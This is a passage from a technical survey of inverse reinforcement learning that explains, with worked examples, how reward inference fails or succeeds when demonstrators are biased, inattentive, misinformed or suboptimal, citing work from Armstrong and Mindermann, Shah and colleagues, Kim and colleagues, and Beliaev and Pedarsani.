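In this example the true β is still the best choice, as it must be on average when the prior is accurate and the calculation is exact. The further advantage that Bajgar and colleagues found from deliberately underestimating β may therefore come from approximations in their method or from their measure of success. They compared the probabilities that the learner and the demonstrator gave to the best action, and did not measure the error in the reward. Their result supports caution about a high β when data is scarce, but it doesn't show how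 far to lower it.

### Options that the demonstrator never considered

A learner can also be wrong about which options the demonstrator was choosing between. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) gives the example of a shopper who buys an expensive bag of peanuts in flashy packaging because they haven't noticed a cheaper, larger bag in dull packaging. A robot that assumes the shopper considered both bags will conclude that they like flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

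If someone picks an option that isn't on the learner's list, the learner can at least tell that the list is wrong. Freedman and colleagues studied the errors that give no such warning. They simulated people choosing routes through four grids with lava, where reaching the goal was worth 2. For each kind of error they generated 24 random pairs of lists, one with the person's real options and one with the options the learner assumed. The loss in the table is relative to a learner with the correct list, so a negative number means that the error helped:

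| Could the person choose the best route on either list? | Learner's list | Average loss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Yes | Omits some real options | 0.04 |
| Yes | Includes extra options | −0.04 |
| Yes | Omits some and includes others | −0.001 |
| No | Includes extra options | 0.23 |
| No | Omits some and includes others | 2.06 |

The median loss was zero in every row because most errors didn't change the learner's policy. The first two rows mirror each other because swapping the real and assumed lists reverses the sign of the loss when the best route is on both lists, as the person chooses that route either way. Freedman and colleagues prove that the average loss is zero whenever the person would make the same choice from both lists and each pair of lists is as likely as its reverse. Omitting options still tended to make the learner overconfident, and adding them tended to make it underconfident.

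The last row includes a loss of 24.7. The worst cases arise when the person's choice is the worst option on the learner's list. Suppose someone can choose only between two long routes through lava and takes the one with slightly less lava. If the learner's list omits the other route and includes shorter routes with less lava, the learner infers that this person likes both lava and long journeys.

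Freedman and colleagues also tried a more natural bias. Their simulated person assumed that a route has to end at the goal, so they never considered a route that avoided the lava but ended elsewhere. The learner treated this route as one the person had considered and rejected. This single error caused a loss of 0.67.

They advise assuming a long list of options, because the chosen option is then less likely to be the worst on the list. But in both the peanut and lava examples, the learner's list was already too long, and each added option is one more that the learner may treat as rejected by the person.

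## Can a demonstrator's biases be learned together with the reward?

If assuming the wrong bias distorts the inferred reward, the analyst can try to estimate the bias from the data too. The analyst must then infer both what the demonstrator wants and how the demonstrator chooses actions to get it, but the data contain only the behavior that results from the two together.

### Many explanations for one behaviour

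Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, call the unknown behavioural model a *planner*. A planner p maps a reward R to a policy, and the pair (p, R) fits the observed policy π if p(R) = π. For any policy and any reward, some planner makes the pair fit, because a planner can return π whatever the reward is.

Suppose the office worker always buys the doughnut. At least four pairs fit:

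| Planner | Reward | What the pair implies about her |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Considers only the next step | 6 for the doughnut, 10 for the café meal, −1 per block | She prefers the café but is short-sighted |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else | She wants to do exactly what she does |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else | She hates everything she does |
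| Ignores the reward | 0 everywhere | She wants nothing |

A planner p with reward R also produces the same actions as −p with −R, where −p is the planner that does with any reward what p would do with its negative. For example, a person who skilfully pursues what she likes acts just like a person with the opposite tastes who skilfully pursues what she likes least.

Observing an optimal demonstrator in more environments usually narrows down the reward, but it can't separate these mirror images, because they make the same predictions in every environment. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier theorem to show that, for any policy an assistant follows, some reward that fits the demonstrator's behaviour gives that policy a loss at least half as large as the largest possible loss.

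### Whether simplicity can choose

Choosing the simplest pair that fits does not reliably identify the intended one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a planner and a reward. Running the planner on the reward turns any pair that fits into a program for the policy. A few more lines turn that program into a planner that ignores the reward and follows the policy, or into a reward function that gives 1 for following the policy. The last three pairs in the table are therefore at most a few lines longer than the shortest pair that fits. The mirror image of the intended pair is also about as short as the original, since it only adds two minus signs.

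This shows that the intended pair can't be much simpler than the degenerate ones, but it could still be the simplest. That would happen if the shortest program for the office worker's behaviour ran her real planner on her real reward, in which case the degenerate pairs would each be slightly longer. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture, plausibly but without proof, that the intended pair is more complex than the degenerate ones. They argue that it must record, for instance, how strongly an irrelevant number sways what someone will pay, and why the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. They add that people disagree about which choices are irrational, and that the same person may change their mind, so the intended pair contains information that the behaviour does not.

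The theorem also allows the planner to be any function. Restricting the planner makes it possible to choose between explanations that fit the data equally well. The Boltzmann model with a positive β excludes the mirror image, and fixing the discount factor at 0.9 excludes a planner that considers only immediate rewards. Armstrong and Mindermann call such restrictions *normative assumptions*, because observation alone can't justify them.

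Evidence about how a person makes a decision might also help. In one of their examples, Alice calls a bet in a poker game against Bob. She may want to win his money and have judged from the cards that her hand is better. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and have judged from his confidence that his hand is better. Her action is the same in both cases, but the steps of her reasoning would distinguish them if we could tell which parts of her thinking represent the cards and which represent Bob.

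### Specifying the possible biases

Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman list the possible biases in advance, including false beliefs and hyperbolic discounting, and use Bayesian inference to estimate them together with the demonstrator's preferences. This works when the biases affect behavior in distinguishable ways.

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, give an example of a bias that shows in people's choices. People typically prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, but after 30 days some take the $100 immediately instead of waiting another day for the $110. No single exponential discount factor explains both choices, because each requires waiting to be worthwhile only if the daily factor is above 100/110, about 0.91. Hyperbolic discounting, which weights a reward d days away by 1/(1 + d), does explain them. The $110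 is at first worth 3.4 and the $100 worth 3.2, but 30 days later they are worth 55 and 100. The reversal is therefore evidence about discounting that doesn't depend on how much the person values money.

Even a correctly identified bias can take different forms. A *naive* hyperbolic discounter plans to resist doughnuts but gives in when near a doughnut shop, while a *sophisticated* one foresees this and takes a longer route to avoid the shop. An analyst who assumes optimal choice would conclude that the sophisticated discounter dislikes doughnuts.

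The main danger is that the true bias isn't among those the analyst considers. Shah and colleagues imagine a student who starts a paper a month before it is due, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline because they underestimated the work. An analyst who allows only for hyperbolic discounting might infer that the student enjoys writing late into the night. Chan and colleagues found that knowing the exact bias can be very valuable, but analysts rarely know it.

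### Learning the planner from many tasks

Shah and colleagues tried to learn the demonstrator's planner without specifying its bias in advance. They assumed that a demonstrator plans in the same way across similar tasks. This alone doesn't rule out a planner that minimizes the negated reward, which would produce the same behavior, so they also assumed either that the analyst knows the reward in some tasks or that the demonstrator is close to optimal.

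They simulated 12 demonstrators on 14 by 14 grids, each with seven squares that carried a reward or penalty. Six had no random noise. One of these was optimal, and the other five were short-sighted, overconfident, underconfident, or naive or sophisticated hyperbolic discounters. The remaining six were Boltzmann-noisy versions of the first six. The planner was a neural network whose structure imitates the step-by-step calculation of optimal values.

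In the version with known rewards, the network trained on 7,000 pairs of reward and policy to predict policies. The algorithm then kept the network fixed and searched for the rewards that best fit another 1,000 policies. The version without known rewards first trained the network to imitate an optimal agent, then adjusted the network and the rewards together to fit 8,000 policies.

The table shows how much of the best possible reward an optimal agent earned when it followed the inferred reward. The first two columns each show averages over six demonstrators.

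| Learner's planner | Without noise | With noise | All 12 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Network trained on an optimal agent | 87% | 47% | 67% |
| Network trained on a Boltzmann-rational agent | 75% | 85% | 80% |
| Learned from tasks with known rewards | 87% | 92% | 90% |
| Learned without known rewards, starting from optimal | 87% | 86% | 86% |
| Learned without known rewards, starting from scratch | 3% | 3% | 3% |
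| Exact calculation, assuming near-optimal choice | 96% | 48% | 72% |

Learning the planner beat both fixed assumptions overall, but only modestly. For the demonstrators without noise, it did no better than assuming optimality. Choosing the better of the two fixed assumptions based only on whether the demonstrator was noisy would have scored about 86%, the same as learning the planner without known rewards. The clearest benefit came with noisy hyperbolic discounters, where learning the planner with known rewards scored about 99%, compared with about 76% under the Boltzmann assumption.

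The last row shows how much using a neural network reduces the reward recovered. Exact planning recovered 96% of the reward from the demonstrators without noise, although five of the six were biased. Shah and colleagues conclude that the loss from approximate planning is much larger than the gain from learning the biases. The trade-off is different for noisy demonstrators, since exact planning with the wrong assumption recovered less than half of the reward. Shah and colleagues also suggest that biases did so little harm here because a biased agent that eventually reaches the best square still reveals that square's location, which is nearly all a second agent needs to know.

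The planner that started from scratch illustrates Armstrong and Mindermann's problem, because it predicted actions better than any other method in the table but inferred the worst rewards. In new grids with the same rewards but different walls, it predicted 72% of the optimal demonstrator's actions, compared with 64% for the planner that started from optimal.

### Training on behaviour with known rewards

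If some tasks come with known rewards, the learner may not need a planner. Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Supervised Reward Inference*, train a network to infer rewards directly from behaviour. For each training task, the network receives recorded behaviour and a separate set of states labelled with their rewards, and it learns to predict the labels. For a new task, it receives only the behaviour.

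Schwarzer and colleagues prove that, with unlimited training data and a sufficiently flexible, perfectly fitted network, the predictions converge to the average of the rewards that could explain the behaviour, weighted by their probability. This average is enough for choosing a policy because a policy's value is a weighted sum of rewards, so its expected value equals its value under the average reward.

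The average can still be wrong for a particular person. Suppose that 60% of the people who buy the doughnut value it at 8 and the café meal at 5, while the other 40% are short-sighted and value the doughnut at 6 and the meal at 10. Ignoring the effort of walking, the averages are 7.2 for the doughnut and 7.0 for the meal. Bringing everyone a doughnut is therefore the assistant's best single choice, but the 40% would have preferred the meal.

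The experiments used a simulated robot arm. In one test, the demonstrator gestured towards a goal without picking up the object that the robot had to place there. When trained on the inferred reward, the robot covered 82% of the distance to the goal on average, compared with 90% when trained on the true reward. Methods that imitated the gestures made no progress. In a simpler reaching task, the method also did well when the demonstrator consistently reached for the mirror image of the goal, because it could learn from the known rewards that the behaviour was reversed.

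Good results can require a lot of labelled data. In the next test, the demonstrator circled around a wrong position, and the scores again give the share of the distance covered:

| Training tasks | Labelled states per task | Reaching | Picking and placing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 80 | 100 | 0.50 | 0.02 |
| 80 | 10,000 | 0.81 | 0.50 |
| 1,280 | 100 | 0.86 | 0.61 |
| 1,280 | 10,000 | 0.93 | 0.78 |
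| True reward | – | 0.96 | 0.90 |

Most failures occurred when the labelled states didn't cover everywhere the robot might go. The inferred reward was sometimes wrongly high in the areas they missed, and the robot exploited this.

Schwarzer and colleagues also ran a version of their method on Shah and colleagues' grids. For all 12 demonstrators, it matched or beat the planner learned from known rewards. This suggests that the weak results in 2019 came largely from the difficulty of learning a planner and then inverting it.

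The guarantee holds only if new behaviour comes from the same source as the training behaviour. An experimenter could obtain known rewards by assigning people goals, such as "move the cup to the shelf". But people may approach an assigned task differently from one they chose themselves, and Shah and colleagues expect biases to differ between tasks. A log of someone's ordinary life contains no reward labels, so the method needs a second dataset that has them and a reason to believe the two datasets are alike.

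### People who overlook things

Some apparent preferences come from inattention. Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, model a driver who plans with a simplified picture of the road that includes only some of the objects. The probability of a picture C is proportional to

exp( V(C) − |C| + H(C) ),

where V(C) is the true value of acting on the plan that the picture leads to, |C| is the number of objects in it, and H(C) adds a bias for or against noticing each kind of object.

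Suppose the only question is whether the driver notices an ice patch, and the bias against noticing ice is −10. If overlooking the patch lowers the reward by 8 on average, noticing it changes the exponent by 8 − 1 − 10 = −3, so the driver notices it about 5% of the time. If overlooking it lowers the reward by 20, the change is 9 and the driver almost always notices it.

Banerjee and colleagues simulated 100 trips by a driver with this bias and gave the records to an ordinary inverse reinforcement learning method. To simplify the task, they supplied the true rewards for reaching the goal and for hitting cones and parked cars. The method could fit the remaining behaviour by adding a reward for driving on ice, adding random noise and changing the discount factor. The policy that fitted best was noisier than the real driver and sometimes failed to reach the goal. The real driver crossed two ice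 patches between cones about equally often, but the fitted policy crossed the first and mostly avoided the second. No combination of the available rewards and noise could reproduce the effects of inattention in this case, so the poor fit was some evidence that the model was wrong.

Their own method recovered the biases of 1,000 simulated drivers fairly well for ice and cones but less well for parked cars. If overlooking a parked car carries a penalty of 60, a driver with any bias between −50 and 50 will nearly always notice it, so the bias can't be inferred from the driver's behaviour. In a more realistic simulator based on recorded traffic, 12 minutes of driving were enough to estimate three other attentional biases. But they estimated biases only for simulated drivers, and the method assumed that the drivers' rewards were already known, so it doesn't learn biases and rewards together.

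Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, allow attention to differ between features of the reward. They give the example of someone who shows a robot how to carry a coffee cup and concentrates on keeping it upright, but passes a laptop at varying distances. In their model, the probability of a trajectory τ is proportional to

exp( Σ βᵢ θᵢ φᵢ(τ) ),

where φᵢ(τ) is the total of feature i, θᵢ is how much the person cares about it and βᵢ is how reliably they act on it. A single β per person would describe someone who is equally careful about everything.

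The demonstrations determine only the products βᵢθᵢ. If the product for the laptop is zero, the person may not care about the laptop (θᵢ = 0) or may not have been paying attention to it (βᵢ = 0). Merker and colleagues look for features that vary widely across demonstrations, use a language model to discard those that are probably irrelevant to the task, and have the robot ask for new demonstrations that take the remaining features into account.

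They tested the requests on 12 people, who knew that all four features of the task mattered. When the robot named the neglected feature, the new demonstrations raised the learned reward's score by 0.021, on a scale from 0 for the worst available trajectory to 1 for the best. The score fell by 0.018 when the robot just asked for more demonstrations, and by 0.016 when it first showed what it had learned. The effects are small, and the experimenters always told the robot which feature to name. With a fixed dataset, the analyst can't ask for new demonstrations, but wide variation in a feature is still a reason to doubt a low estimate of its weight.

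### Demonstrators who are still learning

A learner's early mistakes are a bias that fades. Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved that even a long record of the learner's choices may reveal only the best choice, rather than the whole reward, if all we know is that the learner has *no regret*, meaning that its average shortfall shrinks to zero.

Suppose a viewer can choose among four genres and picks a thriller every time. The viewer has no regret if thrillers are worth 1 and the other genres 0, and also has none if each genre is worth ¼. The distance between these two lists of rewards is about 0.87, so any estimate is at least 0.43 away from one of them, however many choices are recorded. The no-regret condition limits how much the viewer can lose, but it doesn't require the viewer to reveal anything about options that a sensible person would avoid.

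Boltzmann behaviour supplies the missing information, because such a viewer keeps choosing every genre and chooses better ones more often. Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume a viewer whose estimates of the rewards gradually become accurate and who chooses according to the Boltzmann rule with a known β. If p(a) is the share of choices that went to option a so far, their estimate of its reward is

(1/β) · [ log p(a) − average of log p over all options ],

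plus a constant that doesn't affect choices. They prove that the average error shrinks to zero if the viewer learns fast enough and no genre becomes vanishingly rare in the record.

Suppose β = 1 and an experienced viewer picks thrillers 50% of the time, comedies 30% and westerns 20%. The viewer's reward for thrillers is then higher than for westerns by ln(50/20), or about 0.92. If the viewer's first 100 choices were random, the difference estimated from the first 200 choices would be about 0.45, because half of those choices were random. The difference estimated from the first 10,000 choices would be about 0.91.

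The estimate also ranks comedies against westerns, which the no-regret condition can't guarantee. But if the viewer watches comedies more often only because friends suggest them, the inferred ranking is wrong. The bound also weakens when some option is rare. Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that a perfectly Boltzmann-rational learner would eventually have to know every reward exactly, and real people may not.

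### Telling beliefs from preferences

Economists have long faced a version of the same problem, in which the unknown part of the planner is the person's beliefs. In Rawat and Rust's example, a courier moves between two places and has two possible actions in each. The courier's policy has only two free numbers, which are too few to determine four rewards, four believed transition probabilities and a discount factor.

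In the ferry example, with β = 1 and an alternative road worth 0, a courier who takes the ferry on 27% of trips must value it at −1 on average. If early arrival is worth 5 and late arrival −5, the courier must believe that the ferry is early 40% of the time, since 0.4 × 5 − 0.6 × 5 = −1. If the courier knows that it is early only 10% of the time and late arrival is still worth −5, early arrival must be worth 35, since 0.1 × 35 − 0.9 × 5 = −1.

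The usual solution is to assume rational expectations, estimate the true probabilities from the records and infer the rewards. In this example, that gives a value of 35 for early arrival, which is seven times too high if the courier is misinformed.

When the reward is known, the analyst can instead infer the demonstrator's beliefs. Rawat and Rust cite a study by Anderson and co-authors of professional tennis players, who choose where to aim each serve. A server presumably wants to win the game, so the researchers set the reward to 1 for winning it and 0 for losing. They then used the choices to infer what servers believe about their chances with each kind of serve. They also had to restrict the form of those beliefs, because knowing the reward was not enough by itself.

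Identifying the discount factor also requires extra information. According to Rawat and Rust, Abbring and Daljord showed that choices can identify it under rational expectations with certain restrictions on the rewards. Yao and co-authors showed that observing experts with different planning horizons identifies both the rewards and the discount factors.

A change in conditions can help if it affects beliefs but not rewards. Suppose someone gives the courier accurate statistics on the ferry's punctuality. A misinformed courier who believes the statistics will cut ferry use from 27% to 1.8%, while a courier who already knew them and values early arrival at 35 will not change behavior. Observing the courier on a second ferry route would be less useful, because the analyst would also need to know what the courier believes about that route.

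An analyst can make some predictions without separating the bias from the reward. Rawat and Rust cite work by Kalouptsidi and co-authors showing that the data can determine the effects of certain changes even when it doesn't determine the rewards. If the ferry introduced a toll that the courier counted as a loss of 1, the ferry's average value would fall from −1 to −2 under either explanation, and both predict that the courier would take it on 12% of trips.

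## Can a reward be recovered when no demonstrator is optimal?

An analyst may not know why a demonstrator makes mistakes, but still know roughly how much those mistakes reduce the total reward. For example, the manager of a courier firm may not know why one courier takes odd routes, but be confident that the routes waste at most ten minutes a day. *Bounded suboptimality* is the assumption that the demonstrator's total reward is at most a stated amount below the best possible. The shortfall can come from a slip, a habit or a false belief, and the analyst doesn't need to know which.

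### An optimal demonstrator and some weaker ones

Poiani, Curti and colleagues (2024), in *Sub-optimal Experts mitigate Ambiguity in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, imagine a racing team that wants to know what its professional drivers value and also has records of test drivers and juniors. One demonstrator is optimal. For every other demonstrator i, the analyst knows a number ξᵢ such that

V\*(s) − Vᵢ(s) ≤ ξᵢ in every state s,

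where V\* is the value of the optimal policy and Vᵢ the value of demonstrator i's policy. All rewards lie between 0 and 1.

As we saw earlier, every reward that fits an optimal demonstrator has the form v(s) − γE[v(s′)] − g(s, a), where g is the shortfall of an action that the demonstrator never takes. The optimal demonstrator's records don't limit g, but each weaker demonstrator's records do:

Σ Nᵢ(s) · πᵢ(a|s) · g(s, a) ≤ ξᵢ

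The sum runs over states and actions, and Nᵢ(s) is the discounted number of visits that demonstrator i makes to state s. The left side is the demonstrator's total loss from taking inferior actions, and the inequality must hold for every starting state.

Suppose an expert courier always takes the fast road. The scenic road could then be just as good, slightly worse or terrible. If a trainee always takes the scenic road, and the manager knows that the trainee earns at most 0.5 less reward per trip than the expert, then the scenic road is at most 0.5 worse. In Poiani and colleagues' version of this example, this limit removes a quarter of the feasible rewards.

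The trainee is informative because they do something the expert never does. A colleague who copied the expert would add no information, however good the manager's estimate. The most useful extra demonstrator behaves very differently from the expert but does nearly as well. Someone who takes the scenic road on only 10% of trips and loses at most 0.1 per trip on average also adds no information. The road could still be worse by 0.1/0.1 = 1, which is the largest difference possible.

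These limits restrict only how bad an action can be, so the all-zero reward still satisfies all of them. To exclude it, the analyst also needs to know that some demonstrator is worse than the expert by at least a certain amount. Poiani and colleagues extend their theorem to this case.

They also show how to calculate ξ without knowing the reward. If a demonstrator shares the expert's reward but uses discount factor γ′ instead of γ, the loss is at most 2|γ − γ′| / ((1 − γ)(1 − γ′)). With discount factors of 0.90 and 0.91, this bound is 2.2, which is informative because the largest possible loss is 10. With 0.90 and 0.80, the bound is uninformative because it equals that largest possible loss.

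Using more demonstrators also requires more data. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts* (2024), a preprint of the same work, Poiani and colleagues prove that the amount can grow sharply when the weaker demonstrators take some actions only rarely. They assume the analyst can pick any state and see what every demonstrator would do there, which isn't possible with a fixed log.

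### Dropping the optimal demonstrator

Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, keep the limits but remove the expert. They describe each demonstrator k by an occupancy measure d_k and a declared bound ε_k. The demonstrator's average reward is r·d_k, the sum of each reward multiplied by the share of time spent on it. A reward r is feasible if

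(best attainable average reward under r) − r·d_k ≤ ε_k for every demonstrator k.

Doubling a reward doubles every shortfall, so a bound on the shortfall is meaningful only if the reward's scale is fixed. Kim and colleagues therefore require the rewards to be non-negative and to sum to 1 over all state-action pairs.

The best attainable reward depends on r in a complicated way, but a standard device makes the problem linear. The analyst looks for a reward r together with a function v that satisfies

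v(s) ≥ r(s, a) + γE[v(s′)] for every state and action, and

(1 − γ) · E[v(s₀)] − r·d_k ≤ ε_k for every demonstrator.

The first line forces v to be at least as high as the optimal value. The average of v over starting states, multiplied by 1 − γ, is then at least the best attainable average reward, so the second line keeps each demonstrator within the declared bound. A linear programme can efficiently search all pairs of r and v that satisfy both constraints. For large problems, Kim and colleagues represent r and v with neural networks and penalise violations. They can check the first line only on recorded transitions, so gaps in the data remain a problem.

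Each demonstrator contributes one set of feasible rewards, and the method keeps the rewards that belong to all of them. Adding a demonstrator can therefore never enlarge the final set. It shrinks exactly when some reward still in the set would make the newcomer worse than the declared bound ε′. A simpler test is sufficient but not necessary:

ε′ < α / Z,

where Z is the number of state-action pairs that earlier demonstrators visited and α is the share of time that the newcomer spends on other pairs. To see why, consider a reward that pays 1/Z for each visited pair and nothing for the rest. Every earlier demonstrator is optimal under it, but the newcomer falls short by α/Z. The test is strict. With 100 visited pairs and α = 20%, the newcomer's bound must be below 0.002.

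### Two routes to recovery

Kim and colleagues want the remaining rewards to also be consistent with the records an optimal demonstrator would have produced. They measure failure by the *gap*, the truly optimal policy's largest shortfall under any remaining reward. If the gap is zero, that policy is optimal under every remaining reward. Their two theorems assume that the declared bounds are correct.

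One theorem covers demonstrators who come close to optimal behaviour, individually or on average:

gap ≤ ‖d − d\*‖₁ + ε

Here d\* is the optimal occupancy measure, d is any weighted average of the demonstrators' occupancy measures, and ε is the same average of their bounds. Suppose the fast road is best, and a careful courier with a bound of 0.1 takes it on 90% of trips. The theorem limits the gap to 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3. The constraint itself gives a tighter limit, because if the scenic road were better by x, this courier would lose 0.9x per trip. That loss can't exceed 0.1, so x is at most about 0.11.

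The other theorem is about coverage and doesn't require anyone to be nearly optimal. Take any reward r̃ that makes the optimal policy fall short by more than δ. There must be a demonstrator k and a reward r′, under which the optimal policy really is optimal, that meet two conditions:

1. Under r′, the demonstrator's shortfall is at most ε_k and at least ε_k − δ.
2. The optimal policy's lead over the demonstrator is greater under r̃ than under r′.

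Under r̃, the demonstrator's total shortfall is the optimal policy's shortfall plus the amount by which that policy outperforms the demonstrator. This sum exceeds δ + (ε_k − δ) = ε_k, so the constraint excludes r̃. If there is such a demonstrator for every bad reward, the gap is at most δ. Condition 1 means that a large overestimate of a demonstrator's shortfall is not sufficient.

Condition 2 is harder to meet than it looks. If a reward function gives reward only for an action that the optimal policy never takes, the optimal policy gets no reward, so its lead over any other policy can't be positive, whereas its lead under r′ is never negative. The theorem therefore can't guarantee a δ below the largest share of time that any policy could spend on such an action. In a single choice between two roads, that share is 100%, so the guarantee is vacuous.

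Specialists can still narrow the set through the constraints themselves. Suppose Ana and Ben each make two deliveries a day, to a bakery and a clinic, and each destination has a main road and a back road. The back roads are both better by 0.1, on a scale where the difference between two roads is at most 1. Ana takes the back road to the bakery and the main road to the clinic, and Ben does the reverse. Each loses 0.1 a day, and the manager declares a bound of 0.1 for both. If x and y are the advantages of the back roads to the bakery and the clinic, the constraints are

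Ana: max(−x, 0) + max(y, 0) ≤ 0.1

Ben: max(x, 0) + max(−y, 0) ≤ 0.1

Nobody drives the ideal route, which uses both back roads. With Ana's records alone, that route's shortfall could be as large as 1.1, because the back road to the clinic might be terrible. Adding Ben's records limits it to at most 0.2, because one of them takes the ideal road for each delivery, and any reward that made that road very bad would also put that courier's shortfall over the bound.

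But the constraints also allow x = y = 0, and even x = y = −0.1, which reverses both preferences, so they don't show that the back roads are better. To choose among the remaining rewards, Kim and colleagues use a *baseline* policy that is known or assumed to be much worse than the demonstrators. They pick the reward that puts the demonstrators' average furthest above the baseline. If the baseline takes both main roads, this gives x = y = 0.1, the right answer. If the analyst wrongly chose both back roads as the baseline, the method would give x = y = −0.1.

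The inferred strength of the preferences comes entirely from the declared bounds. The same records would give x = y = 0.3 with bounds of 0.3, and x = y = 0.05 with bounds of 0.05, which are too small and would exclude the true reward. This error would produce no warning, because the feasible set is never empty. A reward that treats everything as equally good satisfies any bounds, even bounds of zero.

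### Specialists in a grid and in a language model

Kim and colleagues tested the method in a 20 × 20 grid with a goal in one corner and 20 portals that carry the agent from one square to another. In one series of tests, demonstrator k knew the first k portals, so the twentieth was optimal. In another, each demonstrator knew only one portal. At portals they didn't know, demonstrators followed the best route that ignores portals. The table shows how far the truly optimal policy fell short under the inferred reward, averaged over 20 random maps:

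| Demonstrators | Method | One demonstrator | Twenty demonstrators |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Growing knowledge | Feasible set | 0.428 | 0.002 |
| Growing knowledge | Maximum entropy | 0.594 | 0.330 |
| One portal each | Feasible set | 0.389 | 0.043 |
| One portal each | Maximum entropy | 0.564 | 0.550 |

The maximum entropy method fails with the specialists because it treats frequent actions as good ones. At each portal, one specialist takes the right action and 19 do what they would do if the portal didn't exist. In a one-off choice with β = 1, this would imply that taking the portal is worse than ignoring it by ln 19, or about 2.9. The specialists violate the most-frequent-action condition, and adding more of them doesn't help. In the feasible-set method, by contrast, the 19 who make the same mistake don't override the one who acts correctly.

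Kim and colleagues prove that, for any values of β the analyst fixes in advance, enough poor demonstrators can lead maximum entropy to a reward that favors the wrong action, even when one demonstrator is almost optimal. They construct a similar failure for a method that learns from rankings.

The grid comparison favours the feasible-set method because the baseline method used β = 1 for every demonstrator, although these demonstrators followed fixed routes and made no random slips. The learner couldn't correct for a wrong β by rescaling the reward, because the rewards had to add up to 1. The score also has a weakness, since a reward that treats everything as equally good would get a perfect 0. The baseline policy is supposed to prevent the feasible-set method from choosing such a reward, so the good results depend on that policy as well as on the bounds.

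A second experiment used Qwen2.5-1.5B, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters. Each arithmetic question required one to five calls to tools such as "add" or "divide". Each of the five demonstrators knew one tool and wrote "unknown" in place of the others. After training, the researchers measured how often the model scored a fully correct answer above one with a single wrong tool name. With the feasible-set method, this win rate rose from 0.637 with one demonstrator to 0.752 with five, and averaged 0.702. With maximum entropy, it averaged 0.323, which is worse than guessing.

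Some of this advantage probably comes from the baseline, which wrote "unknown" at every step and which the maximum entropy method did not use. With five demonstrators, the correct tool appears 20% of the time at any step and "unknown" 80% of the time. Subtracting the baseline leaves +20% for the correct tool and −20% for "unknown", so the selection rule favours the correct tool before any bound is applied.

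Both experiments used a bound of 0.1 for every demonstrator, regardless of skill. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that real bounds may be unknown, and suggest starting with loose bounds and tightening them while monitoring performance on held-out data. But someone trying to recover an unknown reward may have no independent way to measure performance.

### Estimating each demonstrator's faults

A probabilistic method can instead estimate the quality of each demonstrator from the records, provided that it knows who produced which ones. Beliaev, Shih and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, do this for copying behaviour. Their method, ILEED, assumes that demonstrator i follows

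πᵢ(a|s) = ρᵢ(s) · π\*(a|s) + (1 − ρᵢ(s)) / |A|,

where π\* is the optimal policy and |A| the number of actions. The expertise ρᵢ(s) is 1 for someone who acts optimally in state s and 0 for someone who acts at random. It depends on how well the person's skills match those that the state requires, and the method learns both from the data.

ILEED can combine the skills of demonstrators who are each good at different tasks. In one test, an agent had to complete three tasks in a row, and each of three demonstrators had mastered a different one. On the other two tasks, each demonstrator chose the optimal action 1% of the time and otherwise acted at random. ILEED achieved an average reward of 0.70, compared with 0.44 for the best demonstrator and 0.10 for ordinary behavioural cloning. It also scored 0.10 without information about who produced each record. The improvement was smaller on data from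 people who used a robot arm to place a nut on a rod, where ILEED succeeded 66.4% of the time on average, compared with 61.6% for a strong version of cloning.

The method works because random mistakes vary while correct actions are the same, so a mistake that everyone makes is modelled as skill. Behavior within a single state can also be ambiguous. Suppose the optimal policy takes three actions with probabilities of 80%, 10% and 10%. A demonstrator who follows it perfectly has the same action probabilities as one with ρ = 0.7 whose optimal policy always takes the first action, since 0.7 + 0.3/3 = 0.8. Beliaev and colleagues prove that the optimal policy is identifiable if the skills that each state requires are known and the states overlap enough in these skills. In practice, the method has to estimate the required skills too.

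Beliaev and Pedarsani (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, extend the idea to rewards, in a method called IRLEED. They give each demonstrator two faults. Demonstrator i perceives a distorted reward, with weights θ + bᵢ instead of the true weights θ, and acts on it with reliability βᵢ:

πᵢ(a|s) ∝ exp(βᵢ · Qᵢ(s, a)),

where Qᵢ is the soft Q-function for the distorted reward. A courier who consistently overrates scenic roads has a large bias b, and one who chooses erratically has a low β.

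The method fits all three quantities by maximum likelihood. Let Δᵢ be the feature totals in demonstrator i's records minus those that the current model predicts. The gradients are

- for the shared weights θ: Σ βᵢΔᵢ
- for the bias bᵢ: βᵢΔᵢ
- for the reliability βᵢ: (θ + bᵢ)·Δᵢ

Fitting raises the shared reward for behaviour that the model underpredicts, and gives reliable demonstrators more influence over it. Each demonstrator's bias captures whatever is specific to that person. A demonstrator's estimated reliability rises when they earn more of the perceived reward than the model predicts, and falls when they earn less.

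These equations have no unique solution, because adding any amount to θ and subtracting it from every bias leaves the predicted behaviour unchanged. Even a shared reward of zero would fit, with each person's behaviour attributed entirely to their bias. Beliaev and Pedarsani acknowledge that they can't guarantee recovery of the true reward, and they add a penalty on the squared size of the biases. If the reliabilities are fixed, this penalty makes the shared reward the average of the perceived rewards. For example, if three couriers value the fast road over the scenic road by 1.5, 1 and −0.4, the estimate is 0.7. This is correct if their biases cancel out, but if all three overrate scenic roads, the estimate includes their average bias.

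If the reliabilities β are not fixed, the model can reduce the penalty without changing the behaviour by shrinking every reward and bias and raising every β to match. The result can then depend on the starting values and on how quickly the algorithm adjusts each quantity.

For offline use, Beliaev and Pedarsani combined the method with IQ-Learn and added the bias to the Q-function instead of the reward. The table shows results for Lunar Lander with three simulated demonstrators, where 1 is the score of the best demonstrator:

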